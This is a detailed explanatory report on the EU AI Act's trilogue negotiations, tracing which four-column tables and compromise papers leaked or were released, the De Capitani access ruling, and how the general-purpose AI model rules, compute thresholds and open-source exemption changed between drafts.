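# The leaked four-column documents of the EU AI Act negotiations

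## What is a four-column document, and who is allowed to see it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, with stricter rules for systems that pose a greater risk of harm. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, negotiated its wording in closed talks in 2023. The negotiators worked from a very long table called the four-column document, which had the three institutions' texts side by side and a last column for the compromise. Several versions leaked, and journalists published some of them.

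### The trilogue

EU officials call such talks trilogues. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2018), in a case about access to these tables, defines a trilogue as an informal meeting where representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission look for a set of amendments that both the Parliament and the Council can accept. Those two institutions must then approve the result under their own procedures, and they usually do so without substantial change. Parliament told the court that 70 to 80 per cent of EU legislative acts went through a trilogue.

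Parliament sends a team led by its rapporteurs, the members responsible for a bill. The member state that holds the Council's six-month presidency negotiates for the governments. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023.

Most of the drafting happens in technical meetings between the negotiating teams. The teams settle the wording of a batch of articles, and the politicians then confirm the batch and argue about whatever is left. Before each political round, the presidency must also consult a working party of national delegates and then ask Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, for a revised mandate.

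The presidency's notes to the member states record this routine. One is the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), dated 10 July. Two more with the same title followed on 25 September and 24 November. In the July round, two technical meetings led to an all-day working party on 5 July, a Coreper meeting on 14 July and the political trilogue on 18 July. Ten more technical meetings took place before the 25 September note.

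| Political trilogue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | The institutions set out their priorities straight after Parliament's vote on its position, and told the technical teams to work on the whole text |
| 18 July | Agreement on some of the less controversial parts and on most of the chapter on support for innovation |
| 2–3 October | More of the less controversial parts; no agreement on which systems count as high-risk, or on the law's scope |
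| 24 October | Agreement on how to classify systems as high-risk; none on foundation models (models adaptable to many tasks), governance, prohibitions or police use |
| 6–9 December | Twelve topics on the agenda at the start; a provisional deal on 9 December |

The first of these was a formality. CDT, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, called it a "handshake" meeting.

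Comparing the notes also shows how far the presidency, which negotiated for the Council, moved towards Parliament's position. Parliament wanted users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before putting a system into use; the Council's position contained no such duty. In July the presidency asked the governments whether they could accept the duty for public-sector users only. By November it was telling them that some form of the assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal, and its proposal also covered private firms that provide services of general interest. All three notes are marked LIMITE, which means that nobody may circulate them publicly without a decision to release them.

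### Reading the table

Each row holds a small unit of the law, often a single sentence or list item. Rows are numbered, and inserted rows add a letter, so 309a follows 309. The columns, from left to right, contain the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the "Draft Agreement". Bold italics mark additions to the Commission's text, and strikethrough marks deletions. This formatting disappears when someone copies the table as plain text, so the old and new words run together. For example, "puthave" in the July table is "put" struck out and "have" added.

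A colour in the margin gives the state of play:

- **Green:** the negotiators have provisionally agreed the row at technical level.
- **Yellow:** they have agreed it subject to final checks, in 2023 by the Parliament.
- **Red:** the row waits for a political decision.

Square brackets similarly mark words within a row that depend on a larger open question, such as governance or exceptions for the police. Even a green row is provisional, because the political trilogue still has to confirm it and the presidency still has to clear it with the ambassadors.

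The version the presidency sent to Coreper on 24 November has a fifth column, headed "Presidency", for its compromise proposals on points still in dispute. That table is therefore the Council's internal working copy, and the fifth column shows what the presidency wanted to offer, which had not been agreed. The Council of the EU (2026) kept the four columns and the colours for the 2026 talks on amending the Act.

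Row 226 in the table of 25 September 2023 is a typical example. It covers Article 9(2)(a), the first step in the risk management that providers of high-risk AI systems must carry out. All three institutions wanted providers to identify risks, but they differed on which ones.

| Column | Which risks | Harm to what | Under what use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Known and foreseeable | Not specified | Not specified |
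| Parliament | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Health or safety, fundamental rights (including equal access and opportunities), democracy and the rule of law, the environment | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Council | Known and foreseeable, and most likely to occur | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Intended purpose |
| Draft agreement | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Parliament's list, in square brackets | Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse |

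The fourth column is close to the Parliament's text. It adopts Parliament's "reasonably foreseeable", its demand that providers estimate and evaluate the risks, and its reference to misuse. It drops the Council's narrower test, the risks "most likely to occur", and keeps little from the Commission except the basic structure of the sentence. The row is yellow, and the whole list of harms is in brackets. The covering note suggests why. The presidency was then asking governments whether they could accept references to democracy and the rule of law in Article 1, so settling the same words in Article 9 first would have made little sense.

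In row 226, the Parliament got a longer list of risks. A few rows down, the Council got a sentence adopted in row 229a, which is green. It limits the whole paragraph to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or adequate technical information. Quoting either row without the other would mislead. Row 226 alone, for example, looks like a defeat for the Council.

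### The right of access

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right of access to Parliament, Council and Commission documents. Under Article 4(3), however, an institution must refuse access to a document on a matter it has not yet decided if disclosure "would seriously undermine the institution's decision-making process", unless an overriding public interest favours release. The case on how this exception applies to trilogue tables is De Capitani v Parliament (T-540/15).

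In April 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a Brussels resident, asked the Parliament for the tables from all its ongoing negotiations. Parliament turned this down as too much work. He narrowed the request to justice, home affairs and data protection, and Parliament found seven tables. It released five in full but withheld the fourth column of the other two, which were on the law governing the EU police agency Europol.

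Parliament based its case largely on how outsiders would react to the text. It said that publication during the talks would bring public pressure on the rapporteur and the political groups, and that national authorities and interest groups would push the negotiators into deciding too early where to give way. It also said the presidency would become warier of sharing information. Parliament cited the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, arguing that releasing even a harmless provision could upset the rest. It added that provisional wording would give the public a false idea of the institutions' positions. The Council and the Commission joined the case and went further by asking for a general presumption that the fourth column stays secret for as long as a trilogue lasts. This would allow an institution to refuse access without examining the particular table.

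The General Court rejected the presumption. The EU treaties call for openness in lawmaking and require the Council, like the Parliament, to meet in public when it deliberates on legislation. The courts had accepted presumptions of secrecy only for files in specific administrative or judicial proceedings, such as merger reviews, and never for legislation. The treaty articles that the Council and the Commission relied on contained no such presumption either.

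The court found Parliament's own reasons too general. Lawmakers in a democracy answer to the public, and people who react to a provisional deal are exercising their democratic rights, especially since such deals usually become law with little change. Outside pressure can in principle justify a refusal, but the institution must show that the pressure is real and that there is a reasonably foreseeable risk of it substantially affecting the decision. Parliament had produced no evidence of either. The public can also understand that a draft may change. Parliament argued that the secrecy was only temporary, but De Capitani had said, unchallenged, that trilogues last seven to twelve months on average.

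Parliament conceded in court that discussions may take place before a compromise is entered in the fourth column. This weakened the argument that negotiators need a private space to think, because disclosing the column would not reveal those earlier discussions. For the same reason, the table may omit offers that led to no compromise.

The court annulled the refusal, but it ruled only on access by request, so the tables did not become public by default. It said expressly that institutions may still withhold legislative documents in duly justified cases. The two Europol tables were also fairly uncontroversial, containing general rules about an agency's organisation and a number of empty fields. In a heavily lobbied file, an institution might well find the evidence of pressure that Parliament lacked in 2015, but it would have to present that evidence for each table.

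### Asking for the table in 2023

Two people tested the right on the AI Act that summer, both through AsktheEU.org, a private website that publishes requests and the replies to them. Schmalenberger (2023), in *Three column AI Act*, asked Parliament for the trilogue text, which he described as "a three column document" at that stage. Parliament registered the request on 22 June but answered about a different law, the AI Liability Directive, on which negotiations had not begun. After he corrected the mistake, Parliament directed him to the website of its internal market committee, which had the four-column document in a folder named "MANDATE".

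Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying in Brussels, asked for the "latest" table and the draft agenda. Parliament registered his request on 19 July, the day after the second political trilogue. *Trilogue AI Act* (Vranken, 2023) shows that the reply led to the same folder and gave the table's date as 23 June.

The fourth column of that table was probably empty or nearly so, though neither reply describes the table's contents. On 14 June the institutions had only exchanged priorities. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation* reported that on 21 June Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, still expected the first political negotiations to take place on 18 July. Schmalenberger's phrase and the name of the folder also fit a table of opening positions. However, the technical teams met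 twice between 14 June and 10 July, and an early meeting could have produced some text.

The date mattered more for Vranken. The Council of the EU's table of 10 July already had draft agreement text for much of Articles 16 to 50, in rows that the presidency described as provisionally agreed with the Parliament. So at least the Council had a fuller table nine days before Parliament registered a request for the latest one, which Parliament answered with the version of 23 June.

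Parliament had done much the same before with the table on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions but cannot bind them, gave the dates in its *Decision on how the European Parliament dealt with a request for public access* (24 July 2023). Four civil society groups asked for the table on 7 February 2022, and Parliament sent a link to a version they knew was outdated because they had seen leaked documents. They appealed on 26 February. Parliament waited until 16 March to consult the Council and the Commission, had both answers by 25 March, and released the table on 27 April, after the negotiators had reached a deal at the end of March.

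The Ombudsman called the delay maladministration. She found no evidence that it was deliberate, although Parliament had acknowledged concerns about disclosure while talks were under way. She advised Parliament to publish such tables proactively where possible. FragDenStaat's *EU Ombudsman condemns EU Parliament for delayed FOI responses*, the complainants' account, gives the wait as 73 days, but it was 79 days by the Ombudsman's dates.

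The regulation allows 15 working days for a reply, and another 15 in exceptional cases, so even a reply that meets the deadline can come too late. For a request that Parliament registered on 3 October 2023, when the third AI Act trilogue ended, the reply would have been due on 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue.

In an inquiry into requests about three other EU laws, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union ...* found that the Council and the Commission released a great deal but often applied the exceptions too broadly. Both cited "external pressure" in general terms, an argument that had failed in De Capitani. Parliament had received only five relevant requests, too few for the Ombudsman to reach a finding.

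Eight years after the judgment, the European Parliament's *Public access to documents* (2026), a resolution of 10 March, called on the EU institutions to comply with it fully. It also asked them to publish trilogue agendas, summaries of outcomes and minutes without waiting for requests. Its sharpest criticism was of the Council, for marking most preparatory documents in ongoing legislation LIMITE and for refusing access to four-column documents. The resolution cited an Ombudsman finding against the Council over papers on the Digital Markets Act, but the list of Ombudsman cases at its start did not include the finding against Parliament over the table for the same law.

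## Which AI Act negotiating documents became public, when, and through whom?

Journalists described more of the AI Act's negotiating papers than they published. Two full publications have firm dates. On 6 December 2023, POLITICO published a compromise proposal on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the term that replaced "foundation models" in the compromise texts. On 22 January 2024, a Euractiv editor published the whole 892-page table. Several other papers are now on the Council's website.

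### Seen, published or released

Reporters often had access to "leaked" documents that their readers had not seen. On 17 October 2023 the Spanish presidency sent governments a note on the coming trilogue, and Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported its main points from a document it had "seen". Two days later Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news item from a German publisher of policy briefings, described what appears to be the same note as "available to Contexte", a French policy news service. This means that Contexte had a copy, but not necessarily that anyone else could read it. Earlier, in July, Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* had also drawn on a document the agency had obtained. Readers of such articles have to trust the reporter on whether a line comes from an agreed row, one institution's mandate or a covering note.

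Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts in the final AI Act compromise* credits POLITICO with publishing the December proposal. Open Future, a digital-policy group, hosts a paper of the same date, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), with "v4" in its file name. On 7 December, *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) cited a "leaked compromise proposal" that Reuters had seen. Within two days, reporters were using "leaked" for both a text anyone could download and one in a newsroom's files.

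The Council also releases papers itself. Its website has the presidency's notes of 25 September, 17 October, 24 November and 28 November 2023, all still marked LIMITE. None has a release date on it, so a reader can easily mistake one for a leak.

| Date | Document | Kind and contents | How it got out | Where to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2023 | Parliament's table | Four-column table, probably little more than opening positions | Parliament published it, as it told Vranken | Page of Parliament's internal market committee |
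| 10 July | 11320/1/23 REV 1 | Four-column table on most of Articles 16–50, with questions to governments | Agence Europe obtained a copy; the Council released a redacted version by 9 August | Table.Media's server |
| 25 September | 13157/23 | Four-column table on Articles 8–12 and most of 51–85, with proposals on high-risk AI and scope | No report of a leak | Council website |
| 17 October | 13921/23 | Table on real-world testing; outline of possible deals on foundation models and police use | Euractiv saw it; Contexte had a copy | Council website |
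| 24 November | 15688/23 | Four-column table plus a "Presidency" column, Articles 1–55a | No report of a leak | Council website |
| Late November | 15695/23 | Second half of the November package: Articles 56–85 and annexes | No report of a leak | Council website has a correction of 1 December |
| 28 November | 16097/23 | Separate compromise proposals on GPAI models and governance | No report of a leak | Council website |
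| 6 December | "v4", no Council number | Separate compromise proposal on GPAI models | POLITICO published this or a closely related text | Open Future's website |
| 21 January 2024 | Full table, 892 pages | Four-column table of the whole Act | Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv published it on 22 January | A law firm's reprint of the fourth column |
| 22 January | Consolidated text, 258 pages | The agreed text alone | Laura Caroli, a Parliament adviser, posted it | Replaced by later official versions |
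| 26 January | 5662/24 | Presidency's analysis of the final compromise text | The presidency sent it to the ambassadors | Danish Parliament, marked public |

"No report of a leak" is weaker than "no leak". Lobbyists and subscribers may have had any of these papers within hours.

### Tracing the 2023 papers

The Council of the EU's July note exists in two versions. The Austrian Parliament's register shows that the first reached Vienna on 7 July and the revised one on 10 July, both marked LIMITE. Table.Media's server hosts the revised version, which a summary record by the Council of the European Union (2023) lists as the paper before the ambassadors when they settled the presidency's mandate on 14 July.

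It is unclear where Table.Media got its copy. The file name is in French, so the source could be Contexte, a French official, or anyone in an institution that works partly in French. No public page shows that Contexte published this table or any other AI Act paper, though its articles are for subscribers. Table.Media's upload is also undated, so the copy may have gone online well after the July trilogue.

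The Council's own release came no later than 9 August, when Hilliard and Chatterjee (2023), in *Council of the European Union Publishes Key Priorities*, reported that the Council had published a summary of the second trilogue. The longer version on Holistic AI's website describes the document as partially redacted and lists the articles it covers. These are the same groups of articles that the July note put forward for confirmation, so the Council had evidently released a paper written before the trilogue, and Hilliard and Chatterjee took it for a record of the outcome. Table.Media's copy has no redactions, so it must have come from another source or from a later, fuller release.

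The September note was probably never a leak. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a progress page for October 2023, lists it among its references with a link to the website of the Council of the EU. The page's footer reads "As of 15 December 2024", so it may have been edited later, but the text stops in October 2023 with negotiations still under way. The Austrian register also lists the note without the LIMITE label that it gives both July versions. The Council most likely released the note during the talks, though neither page proves the exact day.

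The table in the October note covers only the testing of high-risk AI in real-world conditions, and its last column holds the presidency's offer instead of a draft agreement. The Council's mandate had let a test go ahead unless the authority objected within 30 days. The presidency proposed requiring approval, though 45 days without a reply would count as approval. It also proposed cutting the maximum length of a test from twelve months to six, with a possible six-month extension. The Council had no draft wording on foundation models and police use of AI, the subjects that attracted the press, only "landing zones", or rough descriptions of where a deal might lie.

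In November the presidency twice postponed the wording on foundation models, first from its note of 24 November to a second note, 15695/23, and then to a third. The third note, dated 28 November, reached the ambassadors three days before their meeting on 1 December. The Council of the EU attached the GPAI rules to this note as a separate paper, so they are not in the large November table.

The December paper has the most obscure origin, with no Council number, LIMITE stamp or named author. According to a line at the top, bold type marks changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission wrote an earlier version, but someone else may have made the later edits. A drafter's note near the end reads "But instead, bracketed part in 4CD is un-bracketed", where "4CD" means the four-column document. Negotiators were evidently editing that document and the separate paper in parallel,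 so v4 on its own does not give the complete text as it stood that day.

POLITICO appears to have published v4 or a closely related version. The passages that Wolters Kluwer quotes from POLITICO's document match v4 in wording and numbering. Both list the two copyright duties as points (c) and (d), whereas the 28 November version lists them as (d) and (e), which rules out the November paper. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) adds that "various media outlets" published the document, but Paul Keller wrote both this analysis and the Wolters Kluwer one, so they count as one source. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes Euractiv, which again had only "seen" a compromise document.

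### January 2024

Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the technical teams then needed more than a month to finish the wording. The resulting table is headed "Final draft as updated on 21/01" and time-stamped 17h11. The member states received the text that same afternoon, a Sunday. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain, had scheduled a working party for Wednesday 24 January and the ambassadors' vote for 2 February.

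On Monday 22 January Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's technology editor, posted the whole table on LinkedIn, which let readers trace each provision back to the three institutions' positions. Euractiv had previously described papers it had seen. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, quoted Bertuzzi as saying that, given the "massive public attention" to the law, he had "taken the rather unprecedented decision to publish the final text". Shortly afterwards Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, posted a 258-page consolidated version, which was better suited to reading the law from start to finish.

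A Council official told Tech Monitor that the document was an unofficial version, compiled from technical discussions between Council and Parliament experts. The official also defended the timetable, calling two weeks with the text before the ambassadors' vote "exceptionally long" compared with earlier laws. Bertuzzi had reported that national delegates would not have time to analyse the whole text and would have to concentrate on the key articles. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the Act for the German chancellery before moving to Boston Consulting Group, called the schedule "incredibly tight", especially for countries like Germany where each ministry is responsible for its own field.

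Both sides have a point. If other laws get less time, that reflects poorly on how governments check them. The two weeks were actually twelve days, only three of which came before the working party met. According to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), the presidency circulated its official analysis of the text on 26 January. That left one week.

France was using those days to see whether it could assemble a blocking minority, a group of member states large enough to stop the law. It objected to the rules on foundation models and, according to Bertuzzi, hoped to win concessions in the text. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Tech Monitor that such a minority seemed unlikely because Germany would have to use up a lot of political capital. On 30 January the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced that Germany would support the deal. Agence Europe reported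 that this sharply reduced the risk of a blockade. All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. A source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*).

So the publication had no visible effect on the wording, for or against the French position, but it gave outsiders the text one day after the governments received it. According to DataGuidance's *EU: AI Act signed by Coreper*, the internal market committee published the consolidated text on the day of the vote, which was eleven days after Bertuzzi's post. The Danish Parliament's public copy of the Council of the EU's 26 January note may have appeared in between, but it shows no posting date.

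### How the first readers used it

Law firms began working with the leaked text at once. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024) reprinted only the fourth column, which made the table far easier to read but removed most of the comparison between columns. Some of it survives in small labels under the rows, headed "Text Origin", which show whose wording the negotiators used. For example, the recital explaining what counts as an AI system is labelled "GSC", for the Council's General Secretariat.

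Other firms wrote client briefings. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU's AI Act leaked online* could compare the official account of the December deal with the leaked text. The Council's press release had given the maximum fine for supplying incorrect information as 1.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the leaked text set it at 1 per cent. The firm also explained the new exemption from the high-risk rules. The exemption covers listed uses where, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work that a person has already completed. Systems that profile people are never exempt. The article numbers later changed, as White & Case had warned they might.

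The IAPP's article, written on the day of the leak, got an important date wrong. It stated that the duties for high-risk AI would apply only 36 months after the Act's entry into force, and remarked that this long period had gone largely unnoticed in December. Article 85 of the leaked text set a general period of 24 months, as the IAPP itself reported, and applied the 36 months only to high-risk systems under Article 6(1), meaning AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex II, or a safety component of one. White & Case read Article 85 this way, as did Allen & Overy in *EU AI Act: Key changes in the recently leaked text*. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for recruitment or for assessing creditworthiness, are in Annex III and had no special date, so the 24 months applied to them.

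The final Act kept this division. According to an April 2026 note by the Council of the EU, the high-risk provisions were then due to apply on 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, and all of its rules by 2 August 2027. A company that relied on the IAPP's sentence for a recruitment tool would have planned for a deadline one year too late.

### The same papers in 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that would simplify some rules and postpone others. Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened trilogues on 26 March 2026, and the negotiating papers circulated much as they had in 2023. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* drew on a four-column table dated 15 April that the agency "was able to consult". The agency reported that the points already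 agreed were mainly technical, but did not publish the table with the article.

Table.Media posted the presidency's mandate note of 17 April in full, with its own "Table.Briefings" watermark across the pages. The table inside is time-stamped 13h09 the same day and records the outcome of a technical meeting on 16 April.

The covering note was more sensitive than the table. Parliament wanted to move all the product-safety laws listed in the Act to a section where the Act's high-risk rules would mostly no longer apply. The presidency prepared a counter-offer and asked governments how much further they would go if Parliament rejected it. The last of the four options that the Council of the EU listed was to move some of the laws, such as the one on machinery. A negotiator for Parliament who read this before the trilogue of 28 April would have known what to hold out for. It is uncertain whether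 anyone could have read it by then, because it is not clear when Table.Media posted it.

That trilogue failed after twelve hours over this subject. Bertuzzi (2026) reported the breakdown in *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments* for MLex, a subscription news service he had joined after Euractiv. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the deal moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. This gave recruitment software more than the 36 months that the IAPP had mistakenly announced in 2024.

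The official route was slower again. De Capitani (2026), who had won the 2018 court case on access to these tables, asked Parliament for the agendas and documents of all trilogues held between 24 April and 9 June. He said it was his 27th request for trilogue documents since March 2023. Parliament registered the request on 15 June and on 6 July extended its deadline by 15 working days. It eventually listed the tables for some twenty laws, including the AI omnibus tables for 28 April and 6 May, and promised to put them in its public register. It warned that nobody should treat the fourth column as agreed and that the documents might take some time to appear.

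The reply is undated but must have come after the extension of 6 July. Parliament therefore agreed to release the tables at least a week after the amending law was adopted on 29 June, and about two months after the deal.

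## What did the documents show about the rules for foundation models?

Parliament and the Council both wanted rules for general-purpose AI, but Parliament's rules applied to models and the Council's to systems. A model is the trained network, such as GPT-4, while a system is a product built on one, such as ChatGPT. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk uses, whereas Parliament's Article 28b covered foundation models before anyone had built a product on them.

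The final rules don't closely follow either article. Negotiators wrote the final rules in separate compromise papers between October and December 2023, while the four-column table had no agreed text on foundation models.

### Articles 4b and 28b

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how the Council reached its position in stages. Slovenia's presidency excluded general-purpose AI from the law in 2021. France's presidency brought it in the following year and extended some of the high-risk duties to it. The governments settled their mandate under the Czech presidency in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. By then their views differed so much that they left the details to a later implementing act, which the Commission drafts and a committee of national experts votes on. Kutterer also points out that a provider could avoid the duties by excluding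 high-risk uses in its terms of use.

Parliament voted in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already widely used, and wrote the duties into the law itself. Providers of foundation models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risk they could not remove. The committee version that the law blog Inside Privacy described in May also required them to register each model in an EU database before release. Providers of generative models would have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training data, among other further duties.

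Anyone who followed the talks through the tables alone would have missed what happened next. In its note of 24 November, the Council of the EU listed the articles that negotiators had provisionally agreed in July and early October. The list goes from Articles 16–27 straight to Articles 30–55a, so it skips 28b, and 4b is not on it either. (The same note excludes "EP's Article 4b" from the table, but that is Parliament's article on AI literacy, which happens to have the same number.)

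### The tiers, October to early November

The two-tier approach probably came from the Commission. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) says that the Commission raised it orally at the trilogue of 2–3 October. This account is third-hand, since Open Future was quoting a newsletter that quoted Contexte, but a Parliament official later told TIME that the approach was the Commission's.

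The presidency set out the idea in its landing zones of 17 October. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests and give information to the companies building on it. Providers of "very capable" models would have additional duties. Outside testers, vetted by a new AI Office inside the Commission, would regularly probe these models for weaknesses (red-teaming). Independent auditors would check whether the provider met its transparency duties, and the provider would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as mass disinformation.

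"Very capable" meant beyond the current state of the art. Nobody could measure that directly, so the presidency suggested using training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In October, the Council of the EU suggested that the threshold should match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025, but it gave no number.

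General-purpose systems "at scale" would be subject to their own duties. These would apply once a system reached 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users, with both figures in square brackets. The Digital Markets Act uses the same two numbers to identify dominant platforms. The presidency also suggested a levy on the companies concerned to pay for the AI Office's extra staff.

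The trilogue of 24 October ended without a deal, though the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that one had seemed within reach. According to the firm, Parliament had by then given up its plan to impose the same rules on all foundation models. Parliament made this large concession before the governments of the three biggest member states attacked the compromise.

The presidency then turned the outline into draft law, which Taylor Wessing dates to 5 November and Euractiv revealed on 7 November. The draft called the upper tier "high-impact" models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a companion proposal on enforcement, also dated 7 November. Under it, only the Commission could investigate breaches of certain duties, and it could demand access to a model. According to Euractiv, the offices of Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando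 Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, sent their colleagues a reply the next day with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models. Neither the draft nor the reply is among the presidency's notes to the ambassadors, so the evidence for that week comes from journalists and law firms.

### The breakdown and the three-country paper

On Friday 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting because large member states wanted the rules on foundation models withdrawn. The IAPP reported that France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that the law would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that the law's chances at that moment had looked like "maybe 0% or 10%". There was no political trilogue that day, so the walkout must have happened at a lower-level meeting. The presidency's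 note of 24 November counts six technical meetings since the October trilogue but does not mention that one collapsed.

Italy joined France and Germany in a position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments opposed any two-tier approach for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The paper circulated on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, and Table.Media posted it.

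The mandatory part was small. Each developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how the model works, what it can do and its limits. The governments gave examples of the contents from current industry practice: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. They could be introduced after an observation period if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches, but only after a new impact assessment.

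The three governments mainly argued that risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, so the law should regulate uses. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, which put them closer to the Council's 2022 mandate than the presidency now was. The presidency had already answered their main argument in October, saying that a company that builds on someone else's model cannot make its product safe and lawful without information that only the model's developer has. Kutterer's answer is that systemic risks by their nature do not belong to any single use. Both answers seem right to me, but neither settles how heavy the duties should be, which was the governments' other concern.

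On Sunday 19 November, a day after the joint paper, the Commission circulated a compromise. Euractiv reported that it applied the tiers to "general-purpose AI" and introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The presidency's text of 28 November has the same structure. The duties stay in the law, but a company can show it meets them by following a code of practice that the Commission has approved. A footnote contains a request for a recital on the use of model cards, the three governments' preferred tool. The text drops the vetted outside testers and routine audits from October, although the AI Office could still appoint independent experts to evaluate a model later.

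The Council of the EU told governments that the proposal contained "only very limited obligations". But France, Germany and Italy were still withholding their support as the ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### 28 November and 6 December compared

Eight days separate the presidency's text from the paper marked "v4", and most of the contested clauses changed between them.

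| Clause | 28 November | 6 December | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs (Article 51) |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | A second route into the upper tier | Bracketed criterion in an annex | Criterion in Annex XIII |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act (Article 51) |
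| Model evaluation | All GPAI models | Systemic-risk models only | Systemic-risk models only (Article 55) |
| Adversarial testing | An item in the documentation, where applicable | Duty for systemic-risk models | Duty for systemic-risk models (Article 55) |
| Energy use | No duty | Reporting duty for systemic-risk models, plus an item in every model's documentation | Documentation item only (Annex XI) |
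| Open-source models | No exemption | Exemption, in two competing versions | Exemption from the documentation duties (Article 53) |
| Marking AI-generated output | Duty on model providers | Moved to Article 52 | Duty on system providers (Article 50) |

In the first row, both drafts require a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold to notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that its model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

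The November and December texts treat a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs and sold to a few hundred businesses in the EU differently. Under the November text, neither presumption applies, because the model has half the required compute and far fewer than 10,000 business users. The AI Office could still place it in the upper tier by its own decision. Under the December text, the model has five times the threshold compute, so its provider must notify the Commission. Unless the provider's objection succeeds, it must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack.

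A smaller but popular model, with 10^24 FLOPs and 20,000 business users, gets the opposite result. The November text puts it in the upper tier because of its reach. Under the December text it does not enter automatically, though the Commission may consider its users when deciding whether to designate it. The business-user figure is still in Annex XIII of the Act.

The December text expanded the upper tier and added to its duties, but it eased the rules for models below the threshold. They no longer had to undergo evaluation in line with the state of the art, which the November text had required of every GPAI model. Their remaining duties mostly concerned paperwork and copyright.

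Kutterer doubts that compute is a good measure. Small models with more and better training data can outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold loses meaning over time. Negotiators had considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. A July 2023 research paper had suggested 10^26 as a sign of potentially dangerous capabilities, and Kutterer finds it unclear how the deal's lower figure relates to that idea. The definitions are also circular. Systemic risks are those specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Yet most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models.

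### What survived

Two of the December changes came from questions the presidency put to governments on 28 November. It asked whether they could accept energy measurements in the codes of practice and an exemption for open-source models. By 6 December both were in the text, and the energy clause had become a legal duty for systemic-risk models. Article 55 of the Act does not list that duty separately. On energy, the Act only requires providers to include known or estimated consumption in their technical documentation.

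The open-source exemption was still unsettled on 6 December. One version, in Article 2, exempted open models from the law except for the summary of training content, the duties for systemic-risk models and, in brackets, the copyright policy. The other, in Article C(4), waived all the general duties except "paragraph 1(e)", which no longer existed. In the November text, point (e) was the summary of training content, so the drafters evidently relettered the list without updating the reference.

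Deutsch (2023) reported the open-source exception on 9 December in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*. The adopted version is fairly narrow. Providers of open models don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Open models with systemic risk are not exempt.

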